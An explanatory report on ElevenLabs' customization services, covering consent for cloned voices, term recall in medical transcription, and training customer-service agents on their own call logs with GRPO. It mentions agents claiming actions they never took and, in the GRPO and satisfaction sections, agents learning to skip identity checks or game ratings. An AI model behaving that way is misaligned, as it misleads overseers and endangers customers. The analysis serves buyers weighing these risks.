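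It is less clear how much recordings from a company's live deployments would help. When an agent handles a call, the company's side is ElevenLabs' own synthetic speech, and the other side is a caller whose voice the company has no reason to imitate. Calls with human employees contain the right kind of speech, but often at telephone quality and with office noise in the background, which ElevenLabs tells PVC customers to avoid. For voices, then, the useful part of the deployment data may be the record of which words the agent mispronounced and which ways of speaking annoyed people.

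### An actor as the brand voice

ElevenLabs lets customers clone only their own voices, even when another person consents. Suppose the insurer wants to answer its phones with the voice of the actor from its television advertisements. He has agreed, and the insurer has hours of recordings of him in its archive, but it can't upload them to make a PVC.

The actor has to make the clone himself. He opens an account on a plan that includes PVC, uploads two or three hours of speech, passes the voice check and waits for the training to finish. He then sends the insurer a private sharing link. His advertisements are probably poor training material, since they are short, have background music and use a selling voice that would irritate a customer reporting damage. He would do better to record new audio in the style the agent will use. If the insurer also wants the clone for advertising, it could rely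 on tags or ask him to make a second clone in his advertising style.

ElevenLabs says its voice check confirms that the person making the request was present and actively taking part, but admits that it can't guarantee the uploaded recording belongs to that person. A skilled mimic might therefore pass. The check also doesn't establish which uses the actor has agreed to. He may have intended his voice for renewal calls, only for the insurer to use it to chase late payments. ElevenLabs' terms make the creator of the clone responsible for authorized use. In this case that is the actor, even though the insurer decides what the voice will say. ElevenLabs also says it can trace any generated audio to the user responsible, which would help after misuse but wouldn't prevent it.

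So the insurer and the actor need a contract that covers permitted uses, duration and payment. It should also cover the risks of keeping the clone in the actor's account. He might delete it or let his subscription lapse, and he would presumably have to start the retraining himself when ElevenLabs releases a new model. The insurer should keep a copy of the recordings, with permission to reuse them, because customers can't export a clone, although a second one made from the same audio will sound slightly different.

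The rule also excludes some people who might have good reasons to use PVC. An actor who has lost his voice may be unable to pass the check, and the family of one who has died can't pass it for him. Under the November plan, ElevenLabs' researchers would work directly with the business, which could allow written consent to replace the live check. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it will allow this, so an insurer that wants a particular actor should ask before signing him.

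## Customizing transcription for a field's vocabulary

Murphy uses two similar drug names to explain why ElevenLabs built Scribe v3 Medical, a speech-to-text model for healthcare. Cycloserine treats tuberculosis, while cyclosporine suppresses the immune system, for example after an organ transplant. If a model writes "cyclosporine" when a doctor says "cycloserine", a patient who needs an antibiotic could get a drug that weakens their defenses against the infection. Other businesses also need specific terms transcribed correctly, such as an insurer's plan names or its callers' street names.

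### Why rare words go missing

A speech-to-text model has to weigh how well a word fits the sound against how likely that word is in the sentence. Today's models learn both together from recordings paired with transcripts, but they behave roughly as if they multiplied two probabilities:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | surrounding words)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a doctor mumbles "cycloserine" on a bad line, and the sound fits that word twice as well as "cyclosporine". If cyclosporine is ten times as common in such sentences in the training data, the odds for cycloserine are 2 × 1/10, or one to five, and the model writes "cyclosporine". A nurse in a tuberculosis clinic would probably get it right, because she hears cycloserine far more often.

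These errors are hard to spot because the wrong word is often a real, plausible term. Appen's *MedTerm-90* (2026), a test of seven transcription services on doctors' dictation, found that all seven wrote hyponatremia (too little sodium in the blood) as "hypernatremia" (too much). Two transcribed Toradol, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, as tramadol, an opioid.

### Measuring the words that matter

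Word error rate (WER), the usual measure of transcription accuracy, hides such mistakes because it counts every wrong, missing or added word equally. Take the 20-word order "Please start the patient on cycloserine 250 milligrams by mouth twice daily for two weeks, then return for blood tests." A transcript that gets only the drug name wrong has a WER of 1/20, or 5%, the same as one that only leaves out "please".

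Term recall, the share of important terms in the speech that the transcript gets right, is more useful here. If the drug name is the only term on the list, recall for this order is 0%. Precision is the share of listed terms in the transcript that the speaker actually said, and it falls when a model inserts terms nobody used. Some vendors instead report a keyword error rate, which is roughly 100% minus recall. The definition varies slightly between vendors. Figures from Speechmatics, a British transcription company, add up to 100% (4.0% errors and 96.0% recall), while those in Deepgram's *Nova-3 Medical Model* (2025) add up to slightly more (6.79% and 93.99%).

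A lower WER doesn't guarantee better recall. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) compared models for transcribing breast cancer team meetings. NVIDIA's Parakeet had a mean WER of 37% and caught 52% of clinical phrases. WhisperX, which builds on OpenAI's Whisper model, had a worse WER of 41% but caught 60% of the phrases. The comparison used only ten test cases, and WhisperX's WER on one was 397%, which is possible because a model can add more words than the speaker said.

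### Lists of expected terms

A business can send a list of expected terms with the audio, use a model trained for its whole industry, or have a model trained on its own speech. The list is the cheapest option because it doesn't change the model's weights.

One way to use a list is boosting. While the software is choosing between possible transcripts, it adds a bonus to those that contain a listed term:

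score = log P(text | sound) + bonus for listed terms

In the cycloserine example, a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. That raises them from one in favor and five against to roughly three to two, so the model writes the right drug. But a hospital that uses both drugs would put both on its list, each would get the same bonus, and the odds would return to one to five. Boosting helps the model choose a rare term over common words outside the list, but it does much less to separate two listed terms that sound alike.

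The other way is to give the model the list as text, which ElevenLabs and Deepgram call keyterm prompting. Limebear writes in *Medical speech to text* that it can capture "potentially hundreds" of specific terms, but he gives no measurements. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, published on 1 December 2026, explains that the French company's model receives the terms after the audio and before the transcript, so it can refer to them as it generates each word. Mistral also found that starting from a larger language model improved recognition of medication names, presumably because the larger model had already learned more of them from text. In October, Mistral's *Voxtral 3* had presented term lists as a way to handle specialist vocabulary without fine-tuning.

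Good public evidence on lists comes from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and mention many names. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Earnings-22*, had a language model pick out the people, companies and products in recorded calls, then cut 15-second clips around them and checked the transcripts by hand. The test set has 630 clips from 46 calls. Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues (2026), in *TurboBias 2.0*, used it to test boosting on an NVIDIA model:

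| List supplied | Term recall | Precision | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 92.7% | 14.0% |
| Terms from all the calls | 74.8% | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Terms from the same call | 83.0% | 92.4% | 12.6% |
| Only terms spoken in the clip | 87.0% | 95.8% | 12.2% |

The third row is the realistic case because nobody knows in advance which terms a speaker will use. Recall rose by about 32 percentage points with almost no loss of precision, while WER fell by only 1.4 points. Processing was about 14% slower. These results depend on beam search, in which the software keeps several possible transcripts open. When it kept only the best choice at each step, the same list raised recall only to 73.4%, probably because the software had often dropped the right term before it received the full bonus.

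Live transcription gained about as much. At a delay of 1.12 seconds, a list raised a combined score for precision and recall from 62.2 to 81.7. That delay would be long for a phone agent, but a version with half the delay showed the same trend.

The comparison of lists also suggests that an insurer should build a short list for each call. If the insurer recognizes the caller's number, it could list her name, street and plans instead of every street in the country. This would only work if ElevenAgents accepts a new list for each conversation, which the insurer should check first.

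Lists can also introduce errors. Durmus and colleagues tested them on six systems, including services from Deepgram, OpenAI and AssemblyAI but not ElevenLabs. Scores for listed terms rose on all six, but WER changed much less, and it got worse for OpenAI's service. One system wrote "Yoran" for a man called Johan without a list, but with one it wrote "Julien", the name of someone else on the call who was also on the list. An open version of Whisper got the company name Sify right, then repeated it more than a dozen times in place of the rest of the sentence. Given a list of names, OpenAI's service once produced the transcript in Swedish.

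Long lists are harder for some models to use. According to *RLBR* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal did well with 100 listed words but worse as the list grew. Fine-tuning it on examples that included lists helped, and reinforcement learning then cut errors on listed words by a further 28% to 44% without making the model worse at other words. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports signs that a similar model got worse at other words when it received a list without this extra training. So a company may get the most from a list if the model has already been trained to use lists.

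It is less clear whether a general description of the subject helps. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) found that free-text descriptions made no measurable difference to WER on oral-history recordings, but AssemblyAI reports that supplying a patient's previous medical note cut missed medical terms by 31% in an internal test. These results are compatible because a patient's note contains the actual drug names, so it works much like a term list, and because AssemblyAI counted missed terms, where an improvement shows up more easily than in WER. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) found that a list of 200 medical terms also lowered WER, cutting Whisper's from 26% to 21% on mock consultations. The terms came from other transcripts in the same collection, so they probably fit the test better than a list a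 clinic wrote from memory would.

### Models for a whole industry

ElevenLabs trains some transcription models once for a whole industry, and every customer in that industry can use them. Scribe v3 Medical is one such model, and Staniszewski said at the November summit that another, for financial services, was in development.

Murphy writes that Scribe v3 Medical recognizes thousands of complex medical terms with "much greater accuracy", but he gives no test figures and doesn't say what he is comparing it with. As of early December 2026, ElevenLabs seems not to have published results or a separate product page for the model. Limebear sensibly argues that the WER of medical transcription should be measured on medical terms, but ElevenLabs hasn't released that figure for its medical model. Murphy also doesn't say whether the model can transcribe live calls, which a phone agent needs, or only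 recordings.

Google has disclosed more about how it built MedASR, a small medical dictation model that anyone may download. It first trained the model on general speech, then fine-tuned it on about 4,560 hours of dictation by 3,844 doctors (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026, *MedASR*). In tests on doctors whose voices were not in the training data, MedASR's WER for radiology was 4.6%, against 10.0% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for Whisper. For internal medicine, the figures were 8.7%, 21.3% and 44.5%.

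Those doctors came from the same collection as the training data, which helped MedASR. On EyeGaze, a public set of medical dictation, its lead over Gemini shrank to 5.2% against 5.9%. That lead depended on an add-on that scores how likely a sequence of word pieces is, and without it MedASR got 6.0%. Much of the advantage on the first test may come from how that collection's doctors dictate and how its transcribers write. This is a weakness in a model meant for every hospital, but it is encouraging for a company that wants to train on its own recordings, since it would test and use the model on the same kind of speech.

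### An outside test of medical terms

Appen, which sells data for training AI, published MedTerm-90 in September 2026. It tests transcription services on 1,413 real dictations by doctors, totaling 90.5 hours across 14 specialties. Telephone recordings make up 70% of the audio, which makes the test more relevant to phone agents than most. Appen chose recordings that none of the tested companies had bought, and it did not give any service a list of terms.

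The scoring covered 30,017 medical terms and values that clinicians had checked. Appen accepted any form that clinicians use, so "b.i.d." counted as "twice daily", but it rejected misspellings such as "Unglyza" for the diabetes drug Onglyza.

ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, the general model that Scribe v3 has since replaced, had the highest recall at 83.35%, which means it missed about one term in six. OpenAI's service followed with 81.79% and Microsoft's with 81.31%, while xAI's came last with 66.74%. On 28% of the recordings, no service reached 85%.

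Amazon Transcribe Medical, the only service in the test labeled medical, came sixth with 76.70%, although it had the best recall for medications, at 83.0%. A good general model can evidently beat an industry model. The test didn't include Amazon's general model, so it can't show how much medical training helped Amazon. For the same reason, Scribe v2's result reveals little about Scribe v3 Medical.

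Appen also graded 6,425 near misses by what could happen if someone acted on them, and rated 191 potentially fatal. Scribe v2 was the only service to turn Mucinex, a cough medicine, into the antibiotic amoxicillin, and Zoloft, an antidepressant, into the sleeping pill zolpidem. Appen has a commercial interest in showing that models need more expert data, but it had no model of its own in the ranking, which makes the order of the services easier to trust than a vendor's. Each recording has a single speaker close to the microphone, and in that respect the recordings are easier to transcribe than most calls.

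### Why vendors' own tests disagree

Companies that sell medical transcription tend to score best in their own tests. The Danish healthcare AI company Corti (2026) reported a word error rate (WER) of 1.4% for its own model and 18.1% for ElevenLabs. Speechmatics reported a WER for ElevenLabs that was less than half Corti's figure.

| Test | Measure | ElevenLabs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corti | WER on English medical terminology | 18.1% | Corti, 1.4% |
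| Speechmatics | WER on clinical speech | 8.78% | Speechmatics, 7.27% |
| Speechmatics | Keyword error rate | 8.51% | Speechmatics, 4.01% |
| Appen | Terms missed | 16.65% | ElevenLabs, 16.65% |

The choice of speech partly explains the gap. Corti's headline test concentrated on medical terminology, and the four other systems it lists, none of them a medical model, scored between 17.4% and 18.9%. In Corti's separate test on real dictation, the gap between its system and Dragon Medical One, an established product for doctors, was much smaller. Corti had a WER of 4.6% against Dragon's 5.7%, and term recall of 93.5% against 92.9%. A hospital that already uses a medical product should expect a difference closer to the second result.

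Error rates also depend on the scoring and averaging methods. A strict scorer can mark "twenty milligrams" wrong where the reference has "20 mg", while Appen converts such forms before comparing them. Deepgram reported a median WER of 3.44% for Nova-3 Medical, and a few very bad recordings would raise a mean but barely change a median. Speechmatics measured a WER of 8.88% for the same product and a keyword error rate of 9.74%, compared with the 6.79% Deepgram had reported.

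Speechmatics and Corti don't say which version of Scribe they tested, and Deepgram has since upgraded its medical model for recordings. Their results can't settle how good ElevenLabs' current models are, but they do show that a buyer shouldn't compare different vendors' WERs unless they come from the same recordings and scoring rules.

### Models for one company

ElevenLabs hasn't made clear whether its November offering includes Scribe, so the case for training a transcription model on one company's speech relies on work done outside ElevenLabs.

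Fine-tuning on recordings of people saying a word can teach a model its pronunciation, which a written list usually can't. For example, the English town of Leominster is pronounced "Lemster". A model that hasn't learned this may give the correct spelling odds of only 1 to 10,000, and the bonus from the earlier example would improve them to only about 1 to 1,350. A much larger bonus would make the model insert the name where nobody said it.

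The training recordings can be synthetic. In *Development and multi-center evaluation of domain-adapted speech recognition for human-AI teaming*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open Chinese model for doctors who dictate during endoscopies. They turned written endoscopy reports into synthetic speech, trained the model on that speech, and then trained it again with endoscopy room noise added. They kept all real recordings for testing.

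Yang and colleagues found that training raised accuracy on medical terms from 54.3% to 87.6% on 600 recordings of six doctors. In a later test at five medical centers, it rose from 61.6% to 84.2%, while the overall error rate, measured in characters because the speech is Chinese, fell only from 16.2% to 15.0%. The overall error rate alone therefore makes the training look almost ineffective, while the test on synthetic speech, where errors fell by more than half, overstates its benefit. The general models were run without vocabulary lists, so the results can't show how much of the gain a list would have brought.

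ElevenLabs is well placed to try training transcription models on synthetic speech because it makes synthetic voices. An insurer could write a few thousand sentences containing its plan names and local streets, and Eleven v4 could read them in hundreds of voices, using phonetic spellings for names like Leominster. This is speculation, as ElevenLabs has not announced anything like it.

A company can also start from an industry model and fine-tune it. Google's *Model documentation* presents MedASR as a starting point for developers and links to fine-tuning instructions. This makes sense when an industry has several vocabularies. Limebear gives the example of "MS", which probably means mitral stenosis to a cardiologist and multiple sclerosis to a neurologist. A heart clinic could train a model for its own meaning, whereas a model for all of medicine has to infer the meaning from the conversation.

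Training a model on a narrow kind of speech can make it forget some of what it learned before. *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) found that a small Whisper model fine-tuned on English medical speech got worse at German, though a larger one improved.

Before paying for any of this, the insurer should test on its own calls. Staff could mark the important terms in a sample of recordings and measure recall with the general Scribe model, then with a term list, and then with an industry model if one exists. The sample has to be large enough. For a recall of R measured on n terms, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

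margin = 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / n)

At 80% recall, a sample of 100 terms gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and 1,000 terms gives about 2.5. The true margin is usually wider because a model that misses one term in a recording tends to miss others in it too. The sample should also include calls without any of the listed terms, because a list that helps the model recognize more street names may also lead it to insert some that no caller mentioned.

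## Training an agent's language model on a company's own conversations

ElevenLabs wants to use a company's recorded conversations to train the language model that writes its agent's replies. An insurer that runs a phone agent, for example, soon has thousands of recorded calls, many with some sign of how they went. The caller may leave a rating, ask for a human, or phone again the next day about the same problem. Murphy says the business picks the metric to improve, and the training repeats as new conversations arrive.

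Beyond the comparison to a reinforcement-learning stack, ElevenLabs hasn't said which open-weight models or algorithm it will use, or how often it will retrain. Other companies have published more about training models on live conversations, and their accounts roughly show what the work involves and how much it helps.

### From logged calls to a new model

Suppose the insurer signs up. Its logs hold the transcript of each call, the instructions and documents the language model received, the tools it used and what they returned.

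Much of the early work is discarding calls. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE* how they did this at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. They kept only complete conversations in which a screening model found no faults, such as an agent claiming to have contacted a courier when the log contained no such action. A low rating alone didn't count as a fault. They then balanced the types of problem, because one type made up 37.8% of the conversations in an early snapshot. An insurer would likewise want to stop renewals from crowding out rare claims.

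Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining calls produces a model that behaves roughly like the agent or employees in the logs. To outperform them, the model needs reinforcement learning, but it can't make all its attempts on real callers. Developers can instead replay a logged call up to some decision and have the model generate several new replies, or they can simulate the whole call, with another language model playing the customer. The simulation also needs working tools, so *MUA-RL* (2025) connected the model to an operational database during training.

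The new model is then tested offline on cases kept out of training. If it passes, it answers part of the live traffic while the old model answers the rest. Borovkov and colleagues ran such trials by randomly assigning each customer to one model, so that both groups experienced the same seasons and marketing campaigns. If the new model does better, it replaces the old one, and its conversations become training data for the next round.

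### What a log leaves out

A conversation log records only the answer the agent gave, not what would have happened after a different one, so it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Suppose the agent offered 100 upset callers a callback from a human, and 40 of them ended up satisfied. It made no such offer to 900 calm callers, of whom 720 were satisfied. In the log, 40% of callers who were offered a callback were satisfied, compared with 80% of the others, so a model trained to copy whatever preceded satisfaction would stop offering callbacks. But perhaps only 20 of the upset callers would have been satisfied without the offer, in which case it doubled the number. The insurer could find out by offering callbacks to a random half of its upset callers, though this would give some people worse service for a while.

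Logs also contain only the old agent's conversations, so if the newly trained model makes a mistake that the old agent never made, the training data has no example of how to recover. This seems to have happened at Keeta. Jiang and colleagues found that training on the old agent's logs raised the share of simulated cases the model completed from 79% to 93%, but the share of conversations with a confirmed error also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%.

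### How GRPO scores several attempts

Supervised fine-tuning needs an example of the right answer, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, needs only a way to check answers, as Waters (2026) explains in *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI*. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts by calculating an advantage for each one, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Park and colleagues used the same formula for cloned voices.

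Suppose the model handles the same simulated renewal four times. Two attempts end with the policy renewed at the new address and score 1, and the other two fail and score 0. The scores 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts a little more likely and those in the failures a little less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.7, so rare successes get more weight.

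If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells developers not to use the method on tasks where the model always gets the lowest or highest possible score. This is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, since it can get the model to succeed some of the time.

A penalty for breaking a rule can be too small to discourage the violation. *SENTINEL* (2026) trained a small model on simulated retail support and deducted 0.5 from the reward when the agent changed an order without the required identity check. Suppose the insurer did the same and the fourth renewal skipped the check. The scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the advantages are about +1.5, −0.9, −0.9 and +0.3. The fourth attempt's advantage is still positive because two other attempts scored 0, so training would make the agent more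 likely to repeat that attempt, including the skipped check. To discourage it here, the insurer would have to deduct more than two-thirds of a point.

Long conversations are also difficult because a single score at the end gives every turn the same credit, even a bad turn that the agent later recovered from. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) therefore adds scores for individual turns. It used the airline part of tau-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer and software checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Success rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and from 63.8% to 66.7% for one with 4 billion. The smaller gain could easily be noise. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the airline and retail parts have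 165 tasks in total, so 2.9 points there is fewer than five tasks.

It is also unclear how well an agent's skill with simulated customers carries over to real ones. Tau-bench's simulated customers type their messages, while a phone agent works from a transcript that may contain errors, such as a wrong street name. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaces the simulated customers with real people and keeps the agent and scoring the same, which isolates the effect of the simulation. An insurer could run a small version of this test by having its staff phone the agent.

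### Replacing GPT-5.4 at Keeta

The Keeta project is the closest published case to what ElevenLabs proposes, although its customers write instead of phoning. Keeta's agent handles complaints about late, missing or cold food in seven regions, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues set out to replace GPT-5.4 with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters. After supervised training, they ran the model on part of the traffic and retrained it five times on its mistakes.

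In each round, a frontier model looked for errors in the new model's conversations and identified their causes. If an instruction was wrong or a tool was broken, engineers fixed it and the case was not used for training. This step matters even more for a phone agent, because when Scribe mishears an address, training the language model on that call could teach it to guess at addresses.

When the model was at fault, the researchers cut the conversation at its first wrong decision and had the frontier model write a minimal correction, which a separate verifier checked. They didn't train the model to copy the correction. Instead, the model wrote a fresh reply at that point, while a frozen copy of the same model received the diagnosis and correction in its prompt. At each token of the reply, training pulled the model's probabilities, p, toward those of the informed copy, q:

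loss = Σ q × log(q / p)

The sum covers the 32 tokens with the highest q. Suppose each phrase is one token. If the informed copy assigns "let me check" a probability of 80% and "it's on its way" 20%, while the model assigns them 30% and 70%, the loss is about 0.53. Where the correction doesn't change the probabilities, p equals q and the loss is zero, so the training mostly doesn't change the rest of the model's behavior.

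| Model | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed error | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained on Keeta data | 79.0% | 5.59% | Not deployed |
| After supervised training on logs | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| After one round on its own mistakes | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| After three rounds | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| After five rounds | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
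| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | Baseline |

These are Meituan's own figures, but the report is unusually open about its weaknesses. The 1.7-point lead in satisfaction has a p-value of 0.47, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points worse to 6 points better. Jiang and colleagues rightly call this parity. The drop in errors is larger, but the offline test used the same inspection procedure that selected the training cases, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what that procedure flags. The team also used the same 559 test cases to choose the final version from four variants. This probably makes the final version look only slightly better than it is, since even the worst variant had an error rate of 2.87%.

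The live results didn't follow the offline ones closely. After the first round, the error rate fell by a third, but the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 points to 8.0. Fergal Reid, Intercom's AI chief, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* that no offline test can replace large trials on real customers.

The clearest benefits were speed and cost. The median reply came 27.7% sooner, and fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. That saving counts the cost of running the model, but not of training it or of using a frontier model to inspect conversations continuously.

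Jiang and colleagues considered using GRPO with customer satisfaction (CSAT) as the reward but rejected it, partly because most customers never leave a rating and those who do may give a low one because a courier was late. A company that picks CSAT as its metric should ask ElevenLabs how it plans to handle these two problems.

The project also shows how easily a round of training can go wrong. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the last round's 280 corrections, the model called tools without stopping. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, the model handed customers to a human in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Borovkov and colleagues saw a milder failure at T-Tech, where two such methods lowered the model's next-action accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0% and 68.7%. A service that keeps retraining customers' models needs to catch these failures before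 callers encounter them.

### Airbnb, Fin and Cursor

Conversation logs lack judgments comparing two answers to the same customer, so Airbnb collected these from its support staff. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 employees worked on more than 5,000 live cases with a tool that suggested two replies. The employees marked the better one, said whether they would use it and why, and flagged any missing information.

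| Training data | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.658 | 0.851 |
| Labels added later to old logs | 0.691 | 0.868 |
| Labels made during live work | 0.713 | 0.882 |

The test cases also came from the live labeling, which gives the last row some advantage. But the live labels seem to have been better. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the live judgments about which documents were relevant, compared with 44% of those made later. Even so, a filter removed about a third of the examples before the reply model was trained. Airbnb also cut the time between updates from three months to weeks. The effect on helpfulness was mixed for a 70-billion-parameter model, which was already good.

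The largest commercial example is from Intercom, a customer service software company that has since renamed itself Fin. It trained Apex from an undisclosed open-weight model, using data from its support agent and reinforcement learning based on whether issues were really resolved. The company told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without a human, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at about a fifth of the cost.

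Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* highlights a gaming company whose resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. This is probably a favorable case, and the company's agent had been running on Sonnet 4.0, which is older than the models in the comparison above. The two-point difference in that comparison is a better guide to what training added over a strong general model.

A gain of two points is valuable to a business with millions of conversations, but a smaller one would struggle even to detect it. The number of conversations needed in each half of a trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

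n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 71.1% and 73.1%, each half needs about 7,900 calls. If the metric were a satisfaction rating that one caller in twenty provides, each half would need about 158,000 calls at similar rates.

Fin has since produced a phone version. *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates* (Roche, 2026) reports the company's figure, and Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* adds that the gain is over Fin Voice 1 and that replies come 0.43 seconds sooner. This is the most relevant result for a voice agent, but because it compares two generations of a product, some of the gain may come from changes other than the trained model.

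The coding company Cursor comes nearest to Staniszewski's idea of optimizing with each new interaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses programmers' reactions to its Composer model as rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a live trial, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also used live reinforcement learning on Tab, which suggests what a programmer will type next. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

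Few businesses could copy that pace. Each Composer update uses billions of tokens, because programmers' reactions are a noisy signal and small batches yield little progress. A five-minute phone call contains perhaps 1,000 tokens of speech, so a billion tokens would take about a million calls. An insurer might instead retrain when performance slips. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce risk system that starts a new round of fine-tuning when the seven-day average of its main measure drops by 5%.

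### Would the advantage last?

Staniszewski said that fine-tuning lets a business "extend your own unique advantage". Intercom made a similar argument about itself when it launched Apex, saying that a company using the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else has nothing durable to set it apart. For this argument to hold for ElevenLabs' customers, companies must differ in ways that general models miss, and their live data must capture those differences. Training on that data must also work better than cheaper methods, and the gain must last after the next base model is released and be hard for rivals to copy. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

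Companies do seem to differ. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* gives an example from the investment firm's analysts, who sort documents by whether they are worth reading. General models agreed with them only about half the time when the prompt just stated the task, and the analysts found it hard to explain their decisions. Customer service has similar unwritten judgments. But Fin's success suggests that companies are also alike to some extent. Intercom removes company names and other identifying details from its training data, and Fin trains its models on past interactions from across its customer base. If the resulting models beat general ones, then part of what general models lack is common to customer service as a whole. Comparing a shared model with one trained on a single company's calls would show how much more the company's own data can add, but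 none of these deployments includes that comparison.

Live data captures less of the difference than its volume suggests. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports only 495 examples of bad answers collected in three months from an NVIDIA assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. Many ElevenLabs customers will have fewer. ElevenLabs says it has launched 10 million agents, which handle a little over 15 million conversations a week, or about 1.5 per agent. A few big customers presumably account for most of the traffic, and only they will have much to train on.

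A small amount of carefully checked data can improve a model a lot. Keeta's last round used 280 corrections. Mercor (2026), which sells expert data, reports that fewer than 1,000 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a test of office work. Bridgewater got poor results with labels from non-experts, found that the labels were often wrong, and then sent the disputed examples to its own staff. For the insurer, too, a few weeks of its best claims handlers' time may help more than another year of recordings.

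Bridgewater also made the fairest comparison with cheaper methods, because it worked hard on the prompts first. Better instructions raised general models' accuracy from about 50% to the mid-70s, and the best of them reached 78.2%. An open-weight model trained with a method adapted from GRPO reached 84.7%, at less than a tenth of the cost per task. Training therefore added accuracy that prompting couldn't, although prompting had provided most of the improvement. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Reid describes a similar pattern at Intercom, where Fin's resolution rate rose from 30% to nearly 70%, mostly through better document retrieval and ranking and other work around the language model.

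The case for training is respectable but modest on quality, and stronger on cost and speed. Keeta and Intercom both matched or slightly beat a frontier model for much less money. NVIDIA replaced a 70-billion-parameter question-routing model with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one, cutting the delay by 70% while reaching 96% accuracy. Phone agents need to answer quickly, so speed may be the best reason to buy the service.

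The claim about the next base model is more doubtful. As with cloned voices, trained weights don't carry over to a new base model, though the data, tests and training method do. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor reused the training method from Composer 2 to build Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, another company's open-weights model. Fin moved to a stronger base model for Apex 2.0 and reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0, but it also changed the training data, so the figure doesn't show how much the training still contributes.

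A company that can repeat the training may still not keep its lead over general models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that such gains may be temporary, because general models keep improving. There is some evidence against this. Bridgewater found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on its tasks, though it cost 43% more. At Keeta, without any special training, the newer GPT-6-Luna did worse than GPT-5.4. Neither result is much help in predicting how good the models on sale in a year will be, so an insurer would be wise to repeat the comparison each time a better general model comes out.

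Rivals can't copy the insurer's recordings if it keeps control of them, but they may not need to. Other insurers can use their own renewal calls with the same ElevenLabs service. They can also rent Apex, a model that already has much of the skill. At launch it was available only inside Fin's own product, but Fin now sells access to it. Even Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, claimed a lead of only "a year or more" over his competitors. The insurer's best chance of staying ahead is in work that other insurers' calls don't contain, such as claims on an unusual product. On ordinary renewals, a competitor with enough calls could probably catch up within a few rounds of training.

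## What can go wrong when customer satisfaction is the training target

Murphy suggests two metrics that a business might train its models to improve, and one of them, the customer satisfaction score (CSAT), is an obvious choice for a call center. Ratings are usually too few and too uneven to reveal small improvements, and an agent can raise them in ways the business would not approve of. Training can also change behavior that ratings don't measure, such as whether the agent refuses to give out someone else's details.

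### How much a satisfaction score can show

Suppose the insurer tests a new version of its agent against the old one, with 10,000 calls each. If 8% of callers leave a rating, each version gets 800 ratings. With about 75% of those favorable, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the versions is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 800) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

A rise from 75% to 77% could therefore easily be chance.

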